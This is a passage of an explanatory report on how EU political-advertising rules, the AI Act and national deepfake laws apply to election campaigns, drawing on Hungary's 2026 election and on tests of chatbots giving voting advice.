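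Ireland adopted the necessary rules on 9 October 2025, the day before the Regulation applied in full. *Transparency & Targeting of Political Advertising Regulation*, a page by the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes how the work is divided.

| Irish authority | What it supervises under the Regulation | Related role |
|---|---|---|
| Coimisiún na Meán (media regulator) | Online platforms, search engines, broadcasters, on-demand and video-sharing services with their main establishment in Ireland | Digital Services Coordinator under the DSA |
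| An Coimisiún Toghcháin (electoral commission) | All other providers, such as newspapers and billboard companies | National contact point |
| Data Protection Commission | Targeting and ad delivery that use personal data | Supervisor under the GDPR |

Bressanelli and Bernardi present Ireland as a well-managed example of a complicated system. The electoral commission publishes a complaint form and answers to common questions, and the Irish rules provide for cooperation agreements between the three bodies. However, the electoral commission does not belong to the European cooperation network on elections, where member states exchange experience, because the housing department represents Ireland there. Under the Regulation's preamble, the national contact point should take part where possible.

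If the Dublin-based platform publishes the Dutch rent video without a label, the Dutch authority cannot order it to add one. The authority can send the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, a reasoned notification with a copy of the advertisement. The Irish regulator then has up to a month to give its assessment and describe any action it has taken or plans. If it needs more information from the Netherlands, the month stops running until the information arrives. With three weeks left before the vote, a reply on the last permitted day would come too late. This deadline does not shorten before an election, as platforms' deadlines do, although authorities must deal with complaints about the vote "without undue delay" in the last month.

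The Irish regulator may also lead a joint investigation with the Dutch one. Bressanelli and Bernardi point out that GDPR enforcement relies on similar cross-border cooperation, and that researchers have found it complicated and inconsistent.

Under the Regulation, the European Commission supervises only the duties connected with the planned EU archive of political advertisements, so it cannot intervene as it can under the DSA. One missing label would therefore be a matter for the Irish authorities, but thousands of missing labels might also point to a systemic risk under the DSA, which the Commission would handle. It is still unclear how they would share such a case.

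Member states also set the penalties. The Regulation caps fines at 6% of annual income, budget or worldwide turnover but sets no minimum. Irish authorities may impose fines up to the cap and add a periodic penalty of at most €1,000 a day for a continuing infringement. Over the last 30 days of a campaign, the periodic penalty would total at most €30,000, a negligible sum for a large platform, so deterrence depends mainly on the possibility of a large fine. Bressanelli and Bernardi see a risk that companies will establish themselves where penalties are mildest. The EU's board of media regulators had suggested that the Commission recommend minimum fines, but the guidelines do not address this.

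### Google and Meta leave the market

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertising in the EU, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, followed in July 2025, according to Liberties' *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2025). Liberties, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, is a Berlin-based group that monitors political advertising. Google's ban took effect on 22 September 2025 and Meta's on 6 October, four days before the Regulation applied in full.

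In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta blamed the decision on "unworkable requirements and legal uncertainties" and said politicians could still post and debate on its services without paying. Google objected mainly to the definition of political advertising, which it thought could cover advertisements on "an extremely wide range of issues" that would be hard to identify reliably at scale.

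The companies had some reason to complain about uncertainty. The Commission adopted the format for labels only in July 2025 and published its guidelines on 8 October, two days before the deadline. Civil society groups also worried that the definition of political advertising was too broad and might cover their own advocacy.

However, the difficulty of identifying political advertisements is a weaker reason for a ban, because a platform has to identify them to enforce the ban too. Meta had been labelling advertisements on elections and social issues since 2018, by its own account with more transparency than any other platform. Its objection to the limits on targeting seems more substantial, since it would have had to change how it sells advertising for the sake of a small share of its business.

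Critics disagree about who is to blame for Meta and Google's ban on political advertising in the EU. Who Targets Me, a group that tracks online political advertising, argues in *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026) that lawmakers overreached by adding limits on targeting to what should have been a law on transparency and the verification of advertisers. It thinks the platforms would probably have kept selling political ads under a narrower law. Dachwitz (2026), in *Mit ihrem Verbot helfen Meta und Google der AfD* ("With their ban, Meta and Google are helping the AfD"), a commentary on the German site netzpolitik.org, argues that the companies could have complied but made a calculated choice to ban the ads. Both may be right, because the law made a minor product more expensive to offer and the companies found it cheaper to drop it than to comply.

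The ban may have had a political side effect. Who Targets Me estimates that German parties and other political actors spent about €14 million on online advertisements in the three months before the federal election of February 2025. The far-right AfD accounted for 2.75% of the political spending on the major platforms, while the Greens spent around ten times as much and the CDU and SPD about five times as much each. The ban therefore mainly affected the AfD's competitors. Who Targets Me also says that the disappearance of this advertising probably helped shape the result of the Saxony-Anhalt election in September 2026. The spending figures cannot establish that, because they don't measure how many votes the advertisements won.

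The loss of information is better documented. Google removed seven years of EU political advertising from its public archive. Meta merged its archive of political advertisements into its general one, which made them harder to find. According to Liberties' second brief on Hungary (March 2026), Meta leaves advertisements that break the bans visible in its general archive after an extra click. Google deletes them from public view, so a researcher has to find them while they are running and must already know which advertiser to look for, the brief reports.

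The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (September 2026) reported that Irish politicians' advertisements were still appearing on Meta's services despite the ban. Meta said it rejects non-compliant advertisements when someone makes it aware of them.

### The missing repository

The European repository should eventually make up for much of this loss. It will be a single public archive of online political advertisements and their transparency notices, searchable by several criteria at once. Very large platforms must make their advertisements available through it as soon as they publish them, and other online publishers must do so within 72 hours. The information must stay there for seven years after the advertisement last ran.

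The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/818* (2026) settled the technical arrangements one day before the deadline of 10 April 2026. It describes data formats, registration and automatic transfers from the platforms' own archives, but contains no launch date. Liberties had criticised the draft on this point because it promised platforms enough time to prepare without defining how long that was.

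Six months later, the repository still had no official deployment date. The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026) reported that a pilot version would open on 12 October 2026 for publishers who wished to use it. Publishers will not have to use the repository until its official deployment, which the Commission will announce in advance. Campaigns across the EU have thus run for more than a year without either the old company archives or their public replacement.

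The bans also raise the question of whether the repository must include advertisements that a platform forbids but publishes by mistake. Liberties wants the Commission to clarify that it must. The Regulation supports this view, because a platform that removes a political advertisement for breaking its own terms must still provide access to the information in the transparency notice. But someone who passes off a political advertisement as local news will not have supplied that information, so the repository would have little to display.

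In November 2026 the Commission began work on guidelines for the advertising archives that very large services must run under the DSA, with a call for evidence reported in The Brussels Times' *EU seeks input on ad data rules to fight scams and disinformation* (2026). Liberties' searches of TikTok's archive show why such guidelines might help. Searches for Hungary's two main party leaders returned no advertisements for early 2026, while a search for "Fidesz" returned 29, and changing the dates sometimes changed the results in ways that made no sense.

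### Hungary before the vote of 12 April 2026

Hungary held a parliamentary election six months after the Regulation took full effect. Fidesz, then the governing party, and groups close to it had dominated online political spending in earlier campaigns, so the election was an early test of what would happen once the platforms stopped selling political ads. Liberties covered the campaign in three briefs for the Commission, drawing mostly on research by the Budapest think tank Political Capital and reporting by the fact-checking site Lakmusz and other Hungarian media.

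Nobody in Hungary could enforce the Regulation. Mérték Media Monitor, a Hungarian NGO, asked the justice ministry which authority the government had designated, what penalties it had adopted and whether it kept the required register of non-EU companies' representatives. The ministry replied that it "does not process data" on this. Mérték published the answer on 28 January 2026, eighteen days after the deadline for states to notify the Commission of their penalties. The wording is evasive, but Liberties took it to mean that no preparations were under way. Liberties also found that Hungary still had no working authority during the official campaign.

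The justice minister, Bence Tuzson, was himself a Fidesz candidate, in a constituency near Budapest. Three new Facebook pages that looked like sources of lifestyle tips, light entertainment or regional news promoted short videos of him. According to Political Capital, the pages ran 1,257 paid advertisements between 9 October 2025 and 26 January 2026, and Meta classified 45 of them, or 4%, as political. The total includes everything the pages paid to promote, so some of the advertisements may not have met the legal definition of political advertising. But promoting a candidate through pages set up to look like something else is close to what lawmakers wanted to prevent when they required sponsors to identify themselves.

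Another page, *Nem a mi háborúnk* ("Not Our War"), opened in December 2025 and published only AI-generated videos that played on fear of war. It had a few hundred followers, but some of its videos reached hundreds of thousands of people through paid promotion. From February the page targeted its advertisements only at five municipalities in Tuzson's constituency. Meta had removed 15 of the page's 129 advertisements by mid-February, reportedly for violent images rather than political content. None of the 129 carried a political label or disclosed the use of AI, and the AI Act also has rules on such disclosure. The operator remains unknown, although the slogan matched earlier Fidesz campaigns.

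Political Capital also checked the Facebook pages of 407 politicians and organisations linked to Fidesz and two opposition parties, Tisza and the Democratic Coalition. Between 1 January and 11 February, these pages launched 457 advertisements. Twenty Fidesz pages ran 456 of them, the Democratic Coalition ran one and Tisza ran none. Meta had classified 31% of the Fidesz advertisements as political by 13 February and 71% by 16 February. The correction was large but late, and near-identical advertisements sometimes received different classifications, so the ban puts parties that obey it at a disadvantage.

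Meta's own rules may be part of the explanation. The English version of its policy covers any advertisement by, on behalf of or about a candidate. Liberties found that the Hungarian version can be read more narrowly, as covering a candidate's advertisement only if it aims to influence the election. Meta's practice in Hungary matched the narrower reading, and candidates could often promote themselves as providers of local information. Liberties allows that the difference in wording may be a translation error, though a convenient one, because Meta could claim to enforce an EU-wide ban without blocking known politicians' accounts. The Regulation is closer to the English version, since it covers a candidate's messages unless they are purely private or commercial.

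### The official campaign and its aftermath

The methods became bolder after the official campaign began on 21 February. Liberties' third brief (April 2026) reports that the National Resistance Movement, a group linked to the pro-government influencer network Megafon, had launched 183 political advertisements since Meta's ban began. Meta eventually classified 84% of them as political, often after they had reached a large audience. Political Capital estimated that the advertisements cost at least 73 million forints (about €200,000). When Meta removed an advertisement, the group often resubmitted it with small changes. Meta handled the advertisements individually, and Liberties found no sign that it took effective action against the group itself.

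On 30 March, less than two weeks before Hungary's national election, someone created a Facebook profile under the false name "Spingler Károly", using a Russian businessman's photograph. Within days the profile had bought at least 34 advertisements that supported the government or attacked Tisza, for about €5,000. Liberties puts their audience at 6.8 million or more before Meta removed many of the advertisements. Hungary has fewer than ten million people, so this figure probably counts some people several times.

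Other pages posed as supporters of small opposition parties and used AI-generated videos to promote those parties' candidates against the Tisza candidate in Tuzson's constituency. The parties denied any connection to the pages. If the Regulation had worked as intended, the real sponsors would have had to name themselves in the label or lie in a formal declaration.

Fidesz lost the election. In a Political Capital telephone survey of 1,000 adults in late March, described in *Hungary's 2026 Election* by Krekó, Demény and colleagues, 73% reported having seen AI-generated content on social media and 90% called its use in politics entirely unacceptable. Of those who had encountered deepfake videos, 52% had been unsure whether a video was real. The survey relies on self-reports and cannot measure how many votes the videos changed. Krekó and colleagues think the campaign only partly succeeded, because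 voters disliked the method and Fidesz faced a more trusted opponent. A similar campaign might still change the result of a close election.

The lack of a Hungarian authority was only part of the problem, because such an authority would have had limited power over Meta, whose EU headquarters are in Dublin. As worded, Article 23 of the Regulation even places sponsors under the authorities of the state where the provider is established. A Hungarian authority could have acted directly against advertising agencies based in Hungary and sent formal notifications to Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator. Hungarian voters and organisations could complain to the Irish regulator themselves, and it has to deal with every complaint it receives, but they would have had to know this and gather the evidence on their own.

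The Commission had power over Meta under the DSA. Its 2024 election guidelines recommend that platforms which do not allow political advertising verify advertisers efficiently and enforce the ban properly. On 27 March, sixteen days before the vote, Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for the Regulation, told the European Parliament that the Commission was monitoring the effects of the companies' decisions in light of those guidelines. After the election, Liberties asked the Commission to examine why Meta had not acted against whole pages and networks.

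Meta's stated practice of rejecting advertisements once it learns of them does not address this criticism. Krekó and colleagues describe advertisers who repeatedly relaunched advertisements as soon as they were removed, keeping them running for several hours each time. A platform that waits for reports will always act after such advertisements have started running.

It is unclear whether Hungary's new government has since designated an authority and set penalties. On 4 November 2026, Commissioner McGrath hosted companies and other interested parties in Brussels to review early experience with the law. The European Commission's *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026) lists legal clarity and easier compliance among the meeting's aims.

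### Paid influencers

As paid advertisements became harder to place, campaigns had more reason to pay people instead. In December 2025, according to the Hungarian news site 444, pro-government influencers travelled with the prime minister, Viktor Orbán, to a European Council meeting and published many posts that matched the government's message. In January a Fidesz candidate used the account of an association she had founded to promote a campaign video on TikTok, which has long banned political advertising. The video reached more than 200,000 users.

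The Regulation covers influencers who are paid, including with benefits such as travel, accommodation or access to events that would otherwise cost money. A post by an influencer who was given a free seat on the prime minister's plane could therefore count as a political advertisement. Under the Commission's guidelines, an influencer who only helps prepare a message has the general duties of a provider, while one who publishes it must also attach the label and the transparency notice.

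Liberties argues that influencers will stay out of the European repository because most of them count as small businesses, but the Regulation does not seem to exempt them. Its article on the repository requires all other online publishers to submit their political advertisements within 72 hours and makes no exception for small ones. Liberties' prediction is more convincing as a description of what will happen in practice. The platform receives no money for an influencer's post, so it has no duty to pass it on, and no authority can easily find out about a private payment that neither side mentions. Liberties wants the planned Digital Fairness Act, an EU consumer law, to create a public register of paid influencer content.

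A firm's size is also a poor guide to its influence. The Regulation eases some duties for small firms, which it identifies by turnover, balance sheet and number of employees. Bressanelli and Bernardi question whether these criteria suit people whose influence comes from their audience. For example, an influencer with a million followers and no staff may have to answer an authority's questions before election day only "where possible".

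## What the AI Act covers in an election campaign

The Political Advertising Regulation requires a label that shows who paid for a message, but not whether the people and events in it are real. The AI Act covers part of that problem, whether or not anyone paid for the message. Lawmakers modelled the Act on product safety law, so its duties fall on those who supply or use AI tools. It has no special deadlines for election periods.

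The Act distinguishes between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and offers it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. If a party makes a campaign video with a commercial video generator, the company that offers the generator is the provider and the party is the deployer. Companies that make the general-purpose models behind these tools have further duties, which only the Commission enforces.

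In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed several of its deadlines. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before much of the original Act was due to apply, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The table gives the current dates.

| Provision | Who must comply | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation (Article 5) | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
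| Ban on sexual deepfakes without consent (Article 5) | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
| Machine-readable marking of AI output (Article 50) | Providers | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | €15 million or 3% |
| Disclosure of deepfakes and some AI-written text (Article 50) | Deployers | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk rules for systems meant to influence votes (Annex III, point 8(b)) | Mainly providers | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |

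The ceiling is the higher of the two amounts for a large company, the lower for a small firm, and the fixed sum for a party that is not a business.

### The ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 bans certain uses of AI. One ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

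Suppose a party makes a fake recording in which a rival promises to cut pensions, and some pensioners change their vote. The recording is deceptive, but an authority would also have to show that it changed people's decisions and that voting for somebody else did significant harm. The Act's preamble gives harm to physical health, psychological health and financial interests as the main examples, and a misled vote is not among them. The party could also argue that its staff deceived the voters and that the AI system only produced the sound.

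The ban fits better when the AI system itself manipulates the voter, for example if a chatbot posing as a neighbour frightens an elderly woman out of voting with false warnings about her benefits. Ordinary campaigning, even when dishonest, probably falls outside the ban.

Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also banned AI systems that produce realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. In the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lawmakers justified the ban by the spread of "nudification" apps and the harm they do, particularly to women. Election candidates are also obvious targets. A company may not offer a system intended to produce such material, or one that foreseeably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer may not use any system to produce it. Labelling the material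 does not make it lawful under the Act without the person's consent.

The AI Act has no comparable ban on fake footage of a speech or a bribe. The Act itself does not stop a party from publishing a fake video of a candidate taking money if the party discloses that the video is artificial.

### Marks for machines and labels for people

Article 50 requires providers to mark the images, video, audio and text that their systems generate, in a format that software can detect. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exempt routine editing such as colour correction, spell-checking and translation, but not face replacement or the imitation of a particular person's voice. The duty covers open-source systems but not a model on its own, though the Commission encourages model makers to build marking in. Someone who downloads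 an open video model and runs it at home can therefore produce unmarked clips. That person may legally become a provider, but no authority is likely to find out.

The deployer must tell people that a deepfake is artificial. Voters must be able to see or hear the disclosure without special software when they first encounter the content, so the provider's hidden mark does not meet this requirement. A notice at the start of a video is not enough if viewers are likely to miss the start.

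Under the Act, AI content counts as a deepfake only if it resembles "existing" persons, objects, places, entities or events. The Commission's guidelines extend this to anything that could plausibly exist, so an invented riot in an invented street would need a label, as would a synthetic nurse who complains about hospital waiting times. This broader reading is useful in campaigns because made-up ordinary people may persuade voters as well as fake politicians do. But it stretches the word "existing", and the guidelines do not bind the courts. A cartoon of a minister is not a deepfake, because nobody would mistake it for a recording.

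A lighter rule applies to deepfakes in evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works. The deployer must still disclose them, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work, for instance in the credits of a film. The Commission gives the example of an altered image that places a politician in a scene clearly meant to mock their decisions. The humour must be evident to the audience, and the ordinary rule applies to works that both inform and entertain. A party would therefore have a weak case if it defended a realistic fake as satire only after voters had believed it.

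Deployers must also disclose that AI wrote a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, including politics. They need not do so if a person has reviewed the substance and someone takes editorial responsibility. The review must at least check the facts, so correcting grammar is not enough. A party that reviews an AI draft of its manifesto in this way and publishes it under its own name need not mention the AI.

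A platform that only carries other people's content is not a deployer, although the Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels. A client that hires an advertising agency and lets it decide whether and how to use AI is not a deployer either. A political party can therefore leave the deployer's duty with its agency by leaving those decisions to the agency.

The Act also exempts people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. *AI Transparency*, from the German technology site heise, reports that the Commission's draft guidelines would have required a label once someone shared on a social platform privately made content that "can influence political opinion". The final text of July 2026 instead exempts deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and spread on social media. This is closer to the wording of the Act, whose exemption does not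 depend on political effect. A supporter may therefore post an unlabelled deepfake of a candidate to a large following, unless the supporter regularly earns money this way or acts on the party's behalf.

The AI Act does not require labels on deepfakes made before 2 August 2026, even if they are still circulating. The AI-generated videos in Hungary's spring campaign therefore did not breach the Act's disclosure rules.

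The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code in June to help companies and other deployers comply with the Act. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the code generally asks providers to combine several layers of machine-readable marking. It also asks deployers to label deepfakes and certain texts. Supervisors will focus on whether signatories follow the code. Non-signatories must show that their own measures work, ideally by comparing them with the code, and can expect more requests for information.

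Signing the code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, but authorities may take it into account when they set a fine. The code is open to deployers, so a political party could sign it. It would have little effect on campaigns that do not intend to label anything.

### Systems meant to influence votes

Annex III of the Act lists uses of AI classed as high-risk. Point 8(b) covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or the way people vote. It excludes systems whose output people do not encounter directly, such as tools for the administration and logistics of a campaign. A program that plans canvassers' routes is therefore not covered. A program that writes what canvassers say is harder to classify, because voters hear its output from a person.

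Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must assess and reduce its risks, check the data used to train it, document how it works and make human oversight possible. A campaign that uses the system must follow the provider's instructions and have competent people oversee it.

These rules will apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, because the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready. France will elect a president in the spring of 2027, before they apply. A system on the market before 2 December stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly, which gives sellers of campaign software some reason to launch early.

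Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on what its provider intends, as shown by its instructions, advertising and documentation. *Guidelines on High Risk AI systems* (2026), an analysis by the European Partnership for Democracy, a Brussels network of groups that support democracy, describes how the Commission interpreted this in draft guidelines published in May. A system can qualify without proof that it changed a vote. But the draft excludes general recommender systems that show political content among other things, although they "de facto, have the potential to influence political opinions". It also excludes general-purpose systems with "sufficient safeguards against a use influencing electoral processes".

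There is a case for excluding recommender systems, since otherwise every social media feed might count as a high-risk product, and the largest platforms already have risk duties under the DSA. Excluding general-purpose systems is more troubling, because a campaign can use an ordinary chatbot for much of what a specialised persuasion tool does. The draft also leaves open how good the safeguards must be, so a chatbot's maker might point to a clause in its terms of use that forbids political persuasion, even if users ignore it.

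Article 25 partly closes this gap. Anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A consultancy that builds a voter persuasion service on top of a chatbot would have to do the risk assessment itself. The original provider must normally help with documents and technical access, but under the 2026 amendments it need not if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that forbids political use can thus avoid both the classification and the duty to assist, and the consultancy may be unable to comply even if it wants to.

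### National authorities and the AI Office

National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products meet EU rules, enforce much of the Act. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, enforces the rest. Since the 2026 amendments, the AI Office alone has supervised a provider when one company or group makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it. It also supervises AI systems that form part of a very large platform or search engine. It is responsible for deployers only if they belong to the provider's group.

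If a party makes a deepfake with Google's video generator, the AI Office supervises Google's marking of the video, while a national authority supervises the party's label. If the party uses an app from a small firm that rents another company's model, national authorities supervise both. For high-risk election systems, the Act requires states to appoint their data protection authority, or a body with comparable safeguards, as supervisor. Without this rule, a ministry might inspect the opposition's campaign tools.

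Parties usually have their seat in the country where they campaign, so under the AI Act, unlike under the DSA, that country's authority has power over the main actor. But states have been slow to set up their authorities, and lawmakers cited this delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The duty to disclose deepfakes still applied on schedule.

A national authority that suspects a provider under the AI Office's supervision of breaking the Act can send the Office a reasoned request to intervene. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will, by which time a Spanish campaign could be long over.

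### Three campaign uses

Suppose a party posts a video in which an AI-generated version of a rival praises a plan she has never supported, and a caption throughout explains that AI made it. The party, as the deployer, has met its duty under Article 50, so the national authority has nothing to enforce. The rival can still sue for defamation or complain under electoral law, because the label doesn't affect whether the video is illegal under other rules. If the party pays to promote the video, the video also needs the political advertising label.

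The label is lost if another user crops out the caption and reposts the clip. The Commission expects the party to take proportionate steps to keep its label visible, but someone who only passes on another person's deepfake is not a deployer. The provider's hidden mark may survive the cropping, and a platform could use it to restore the label. The AI Act does not require platforms to do this, though the DSA might require it of very large ones.

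Suppose an anonymous page posts the same video without a label. If a party, an agency or a paid influencer made it, they have breached the AI Act and could be fined up to €15 million, but a private enthusiast would not be in breach. The authority cannot tell which applies until it knows who runs the page, and the Act does not clearly oblige the platform to reveal this. The authority could check whether the generator marked the video, or ask the AI Office to, but a finding against the generator's maker would not take the clip offline before the vote. The authority therefore has no power under the Act over a private person who made the video, and it cannot use its power against a professional it has not identified.

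The third case is a consultant who uses a model to write a different message for each of 100,000 voters. The provider of the system must mark the text so that software can detect it, but the recipient does not see the mark. The duty to disclose AI-written text applies only to published text. The Commission defines this as text accessible to an indeterminate and fairly large number of unrelated readers, and excludes private correspondence. A post or advertisement would count as published, but an email written for one voter probably would not, even if the consultant sent similar emails to all the others on the same day.

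If the consultant's system also answers voters' replies, its provider must design it to disclose that it is an AI. The Commission adds that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, should reveal on whose behalf it acts. The disclosure duty does not apply if the consultant uses the system to draft messages but personally sends them and answers any replies.

The high-risk rules would suit this case best, because the consultant clearly intends to influence votes. But they do not apply yet, and it is uncertain whether typing instructions into an ordinary chatbot changes its intended purpose. The ban on manipulation would not apply to honest persuasion, however precisely tailored. For now, the consultant's main legal constraints are the GDPR's rules on personal data and, for paid advertising, the Political Advertising Regulation. Voters who receive such messages may never learn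 that AI wrote them for each voter individually.

### National laws on deepfakes

Some states regulate people whom Article 50 exempts. In France, a 2024 law extended Article 226-8 of the Criminal Code to AI-generated content. Anyone who publishes such content showing a person's image or words without their consent commits an offence, unless its artificial origin is obvious or expressly mentioned. The maximum penalty is one year in prison and a fine of €15,000, or two years and €45,000 if the content was published online.

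Italy's Law 132 of 2025 made it a crime to cause someone unjust harm by spreading, without consent, AI-generated or altered images, videos or voices that could deceive people about their authenticity. The penalty is one to five years in prison. The law also raised the penalty for using AI to deceive citizens in the exercise of their political rights to between two and six years. The second provision is closer to a deepfake law for elections because it protects voters as well as the person depicted.

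The Danish government took a different approach in 2025, when it proposed an amendment to copyright law that would protect people against realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice. Such imitations would require the person's consent, with exceptions for satire and parody.

The party's captioned video of its rival would probably be lawful under the French provision, because the caption states its origin, and under the Italian one, because the video would hardly deceive anyone. Under a rule based on consent, such as Denmark's proposal, the rival might be able to have it removed despite the caption. The anonymous enthusiast's unlabelled version would be an offence in France and could be one in Italy, although a criminal case would seldom finish before the vote. Having a video removed in the last week of a campaign helps a candidate more than a conviction a year later, but removal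 also poses a greater risk to free speech, because a platform may take down lawful satire to be safe.

Whether such laws are compatible with the AI Act depends on what they regulate. According to the Act's preamble, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises them to. A law that required every video generator sold in a country to refuse to generate candidates' faces would probably conflict with this. But Article 50 allows national law to place other transparency duties on deployers. Under the Commission's guidelines, national criminal law and personality rights also continue to apply to deepfakes. The French and Italian offences concern the publication of harmful content, so they seem compatible with the Act.

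A national ban on all AI-generated images in election campaigns would be a harder case. Opponents could call it a restriction on the use of AI systems, and the government could reply that it was regulating campaigning, a power member states have kept. The Court of Justice has not yet decided the question. A government would be in a stronger position if its law covered all deceptive campaign material, however it was made, because the law would not single out AI.

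### Voluntary commitments by parties

*Digital platforms called to chip in on EU pledges on AI usage* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission has also begun preparing guidance on the use of AI in elections, starting with an invitation-only meeting with platform companies on 23 April 2026. The work is part of the European Democracy Shield, the Commission's programme to protect democratic life from manipulation and interference, and is meant to lead to voluntary commitments by political actors.

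Such commitments could go further than the Act. Parties might promise not to make realistic fakes of rivals at all, to ask their agencies how they use AI, or to tell voters when AI has written a personal message. The EU would need no power over national campaigns, because the parties would agree to these limits themselves. The 2024 code of conduct for the European elections is only a modest precedent, because national parties would have to sign for their own campaigns. A party that signs also accepts a disadvantage that its rivals can avoid, as Hungary's opposition did with Meta's advertising ban.

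## Chatbots that advise voters

An undecided voter can describe her views to a general-purpose chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, and ask which party to support. No campaign sends the reply and no advertiser pays for it. About one in ten Dutch citizens were likely to ask AI for voting advice before the October 2025 election, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025). Many people look for such advice only in the last days before a vote, when they have little time to check it.

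### Three laws that nearly apply

The Political Advertising Regulation fits chatbots least well, because their replies have no sponsor to name on a label. A label also would not make a reply accurate, and Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot voting advice could help and harm voters. Let's regulate accordingly* argues that countries need to address accuracy and bias separately from advertising.

The DSA's election duties apply only to very large platforms and search engines. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results in any format. A chatbot seems to meet this definition when it looks up party programmes on the web before replying. This is much less clear when it composes the reply from patterns learned in training, and a voter may not notice the difference.

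Annex III, point 8(b) of the AI Act classifies a system as high-risk only if its provider intends it to influence votes, but OpenAI and Google offer ChatGPT and Gemini as general-purpose assistants. Simon, in *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*, points to another part of the Act, which requires companies to assess and reduce the foreseeable risks of the most powerful general-purpose models, including harm to democratic processes. That duty concerns the model as a whole, so a company could probably meet it without checking how its chatbot describes the parties in a Hungarian election.

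### ChatGPT and Gemini in the Hungarian campaign

Liberties, the civil liberties group that monitored political advertising in Hungary, also tested how the two chatbots advised voters there. Voksmonitor, a Hungarian voting advice application that compares users' answers to an online questionnaire with the parties' positions, gave Liberties a draft of the questionnaire before opening it to the public. Liberties used the draft to build five voter profiles, each exactly matching the positions of one party with a national list: Fidesz, Tisza, the Democratic Coalition (DK), the far-right Mi Hazánk and the satirical Two-Tailed Dog Party (MKKP).

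The researchers gave each profile to the free versions of ChatGPT, on 23 March 2026, and Gemini, on 24 March. One prompt asked whom the user should vote for, and the other asked what percentage of the user's views matched each party. They repeated each combination ten times, which produced 200 answers. They used a Hungarian internet address and language setting and started a clean session each time. Two people coded the answers independently.

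Liberties' preliminary report *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026) appeared on 7 April, five days before the vote. It analysed only the Fidesz and Tisza profiles in detail. The table shows its results for the direct request for advice. Each column covers ten answers, so 10% is one answer.

| | ChatGPT, Fidesz profile | ChatGPT, Tisza profile | Gemini, Fidesz profile | Gemini, Tisza profile |
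|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked out the matching party as the best fit | 50% | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Mentioned Tisza at all | 10% | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Included parties that were not running | 90% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

Given the Tisza profile, ChatGPT presented DK as a closest match in half its answers. Polls consistently gave DK almost no chance of reaching the 5% needed to enter parliament, and in the week of the election Arning (2026) warned in *2026 Hungarian Elections and AI* that a voter who followed this advice could waste her vote. Only Gemini, and only for the Fidesz profile, openly recommended a party. The other answers were long analyses, some of which began with a statement that the system could not decide for the user but then steered her towards particular parties.

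The percentage scores were no better. ChatGPT gave scores to Fidesz and DK in 90% of its answers, to Mi Hazánk in 70%, to MKKP in 5% and to Tisza in none. Gemini scored Tisza in 90% of its answers, but it scored Momentum, a party that was not running, in all of them. The scores also changed from one run to the next, unlike those from a questionnaire that counts agreements item by item. For the same Fidesz prompt, ChatGPT put the match with the Socialist party (MSZP) at 25–35% in one answer and 60–70% in another.

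The full report followed on 21 July and covered all five profiles. According to GMX's article on the report, *AI chatbots give 'inaccurate and unreliable' voting advice*, ChatGPT failed to recommend Tisza to a voter whose profile matched the party in 90% of cases, and 96% of all answers from the two systems mentioned parties that were not on the national ballot. In April, Liberties had reported that ChatGPT never recommended Tisza. If both figures describe the same ten answers, they differ by one answer, which hardly affects the conclusion but shows how small the samples were.

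Liberties found no sign of deliberate bias and does not claim that the chatbots affected the result. Tisza won a two-thirds majority, and nobody knows how many Hungarians asked a chatbot for advice. In *Orbán Viktor felé terelte a magyarokat a mesterséges intelligencia* ("Artificial intelligence steered Hungarians towards Viktor Orbán"), a commentary in the newspaper Népszava, Rónay (2026) blames old data. The models had fifteen years of Fidesz government communication and press coverage to learn from, while Tisza had risen only since 2024. The chatbots' mentions of many parties that were no longer running fit this explanation well.

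### Tests by Lakmusz and the Dutch data protection authority

A few days before the Hungarian vote, the fact-checking site Lakmusz asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and X's Grok the same questions, with the parties' campaign messages built into them. One question was whom to vote for to stop Brussels from taking away Hungarians' extra monthly pension payments, as though Brussels were about to do so.

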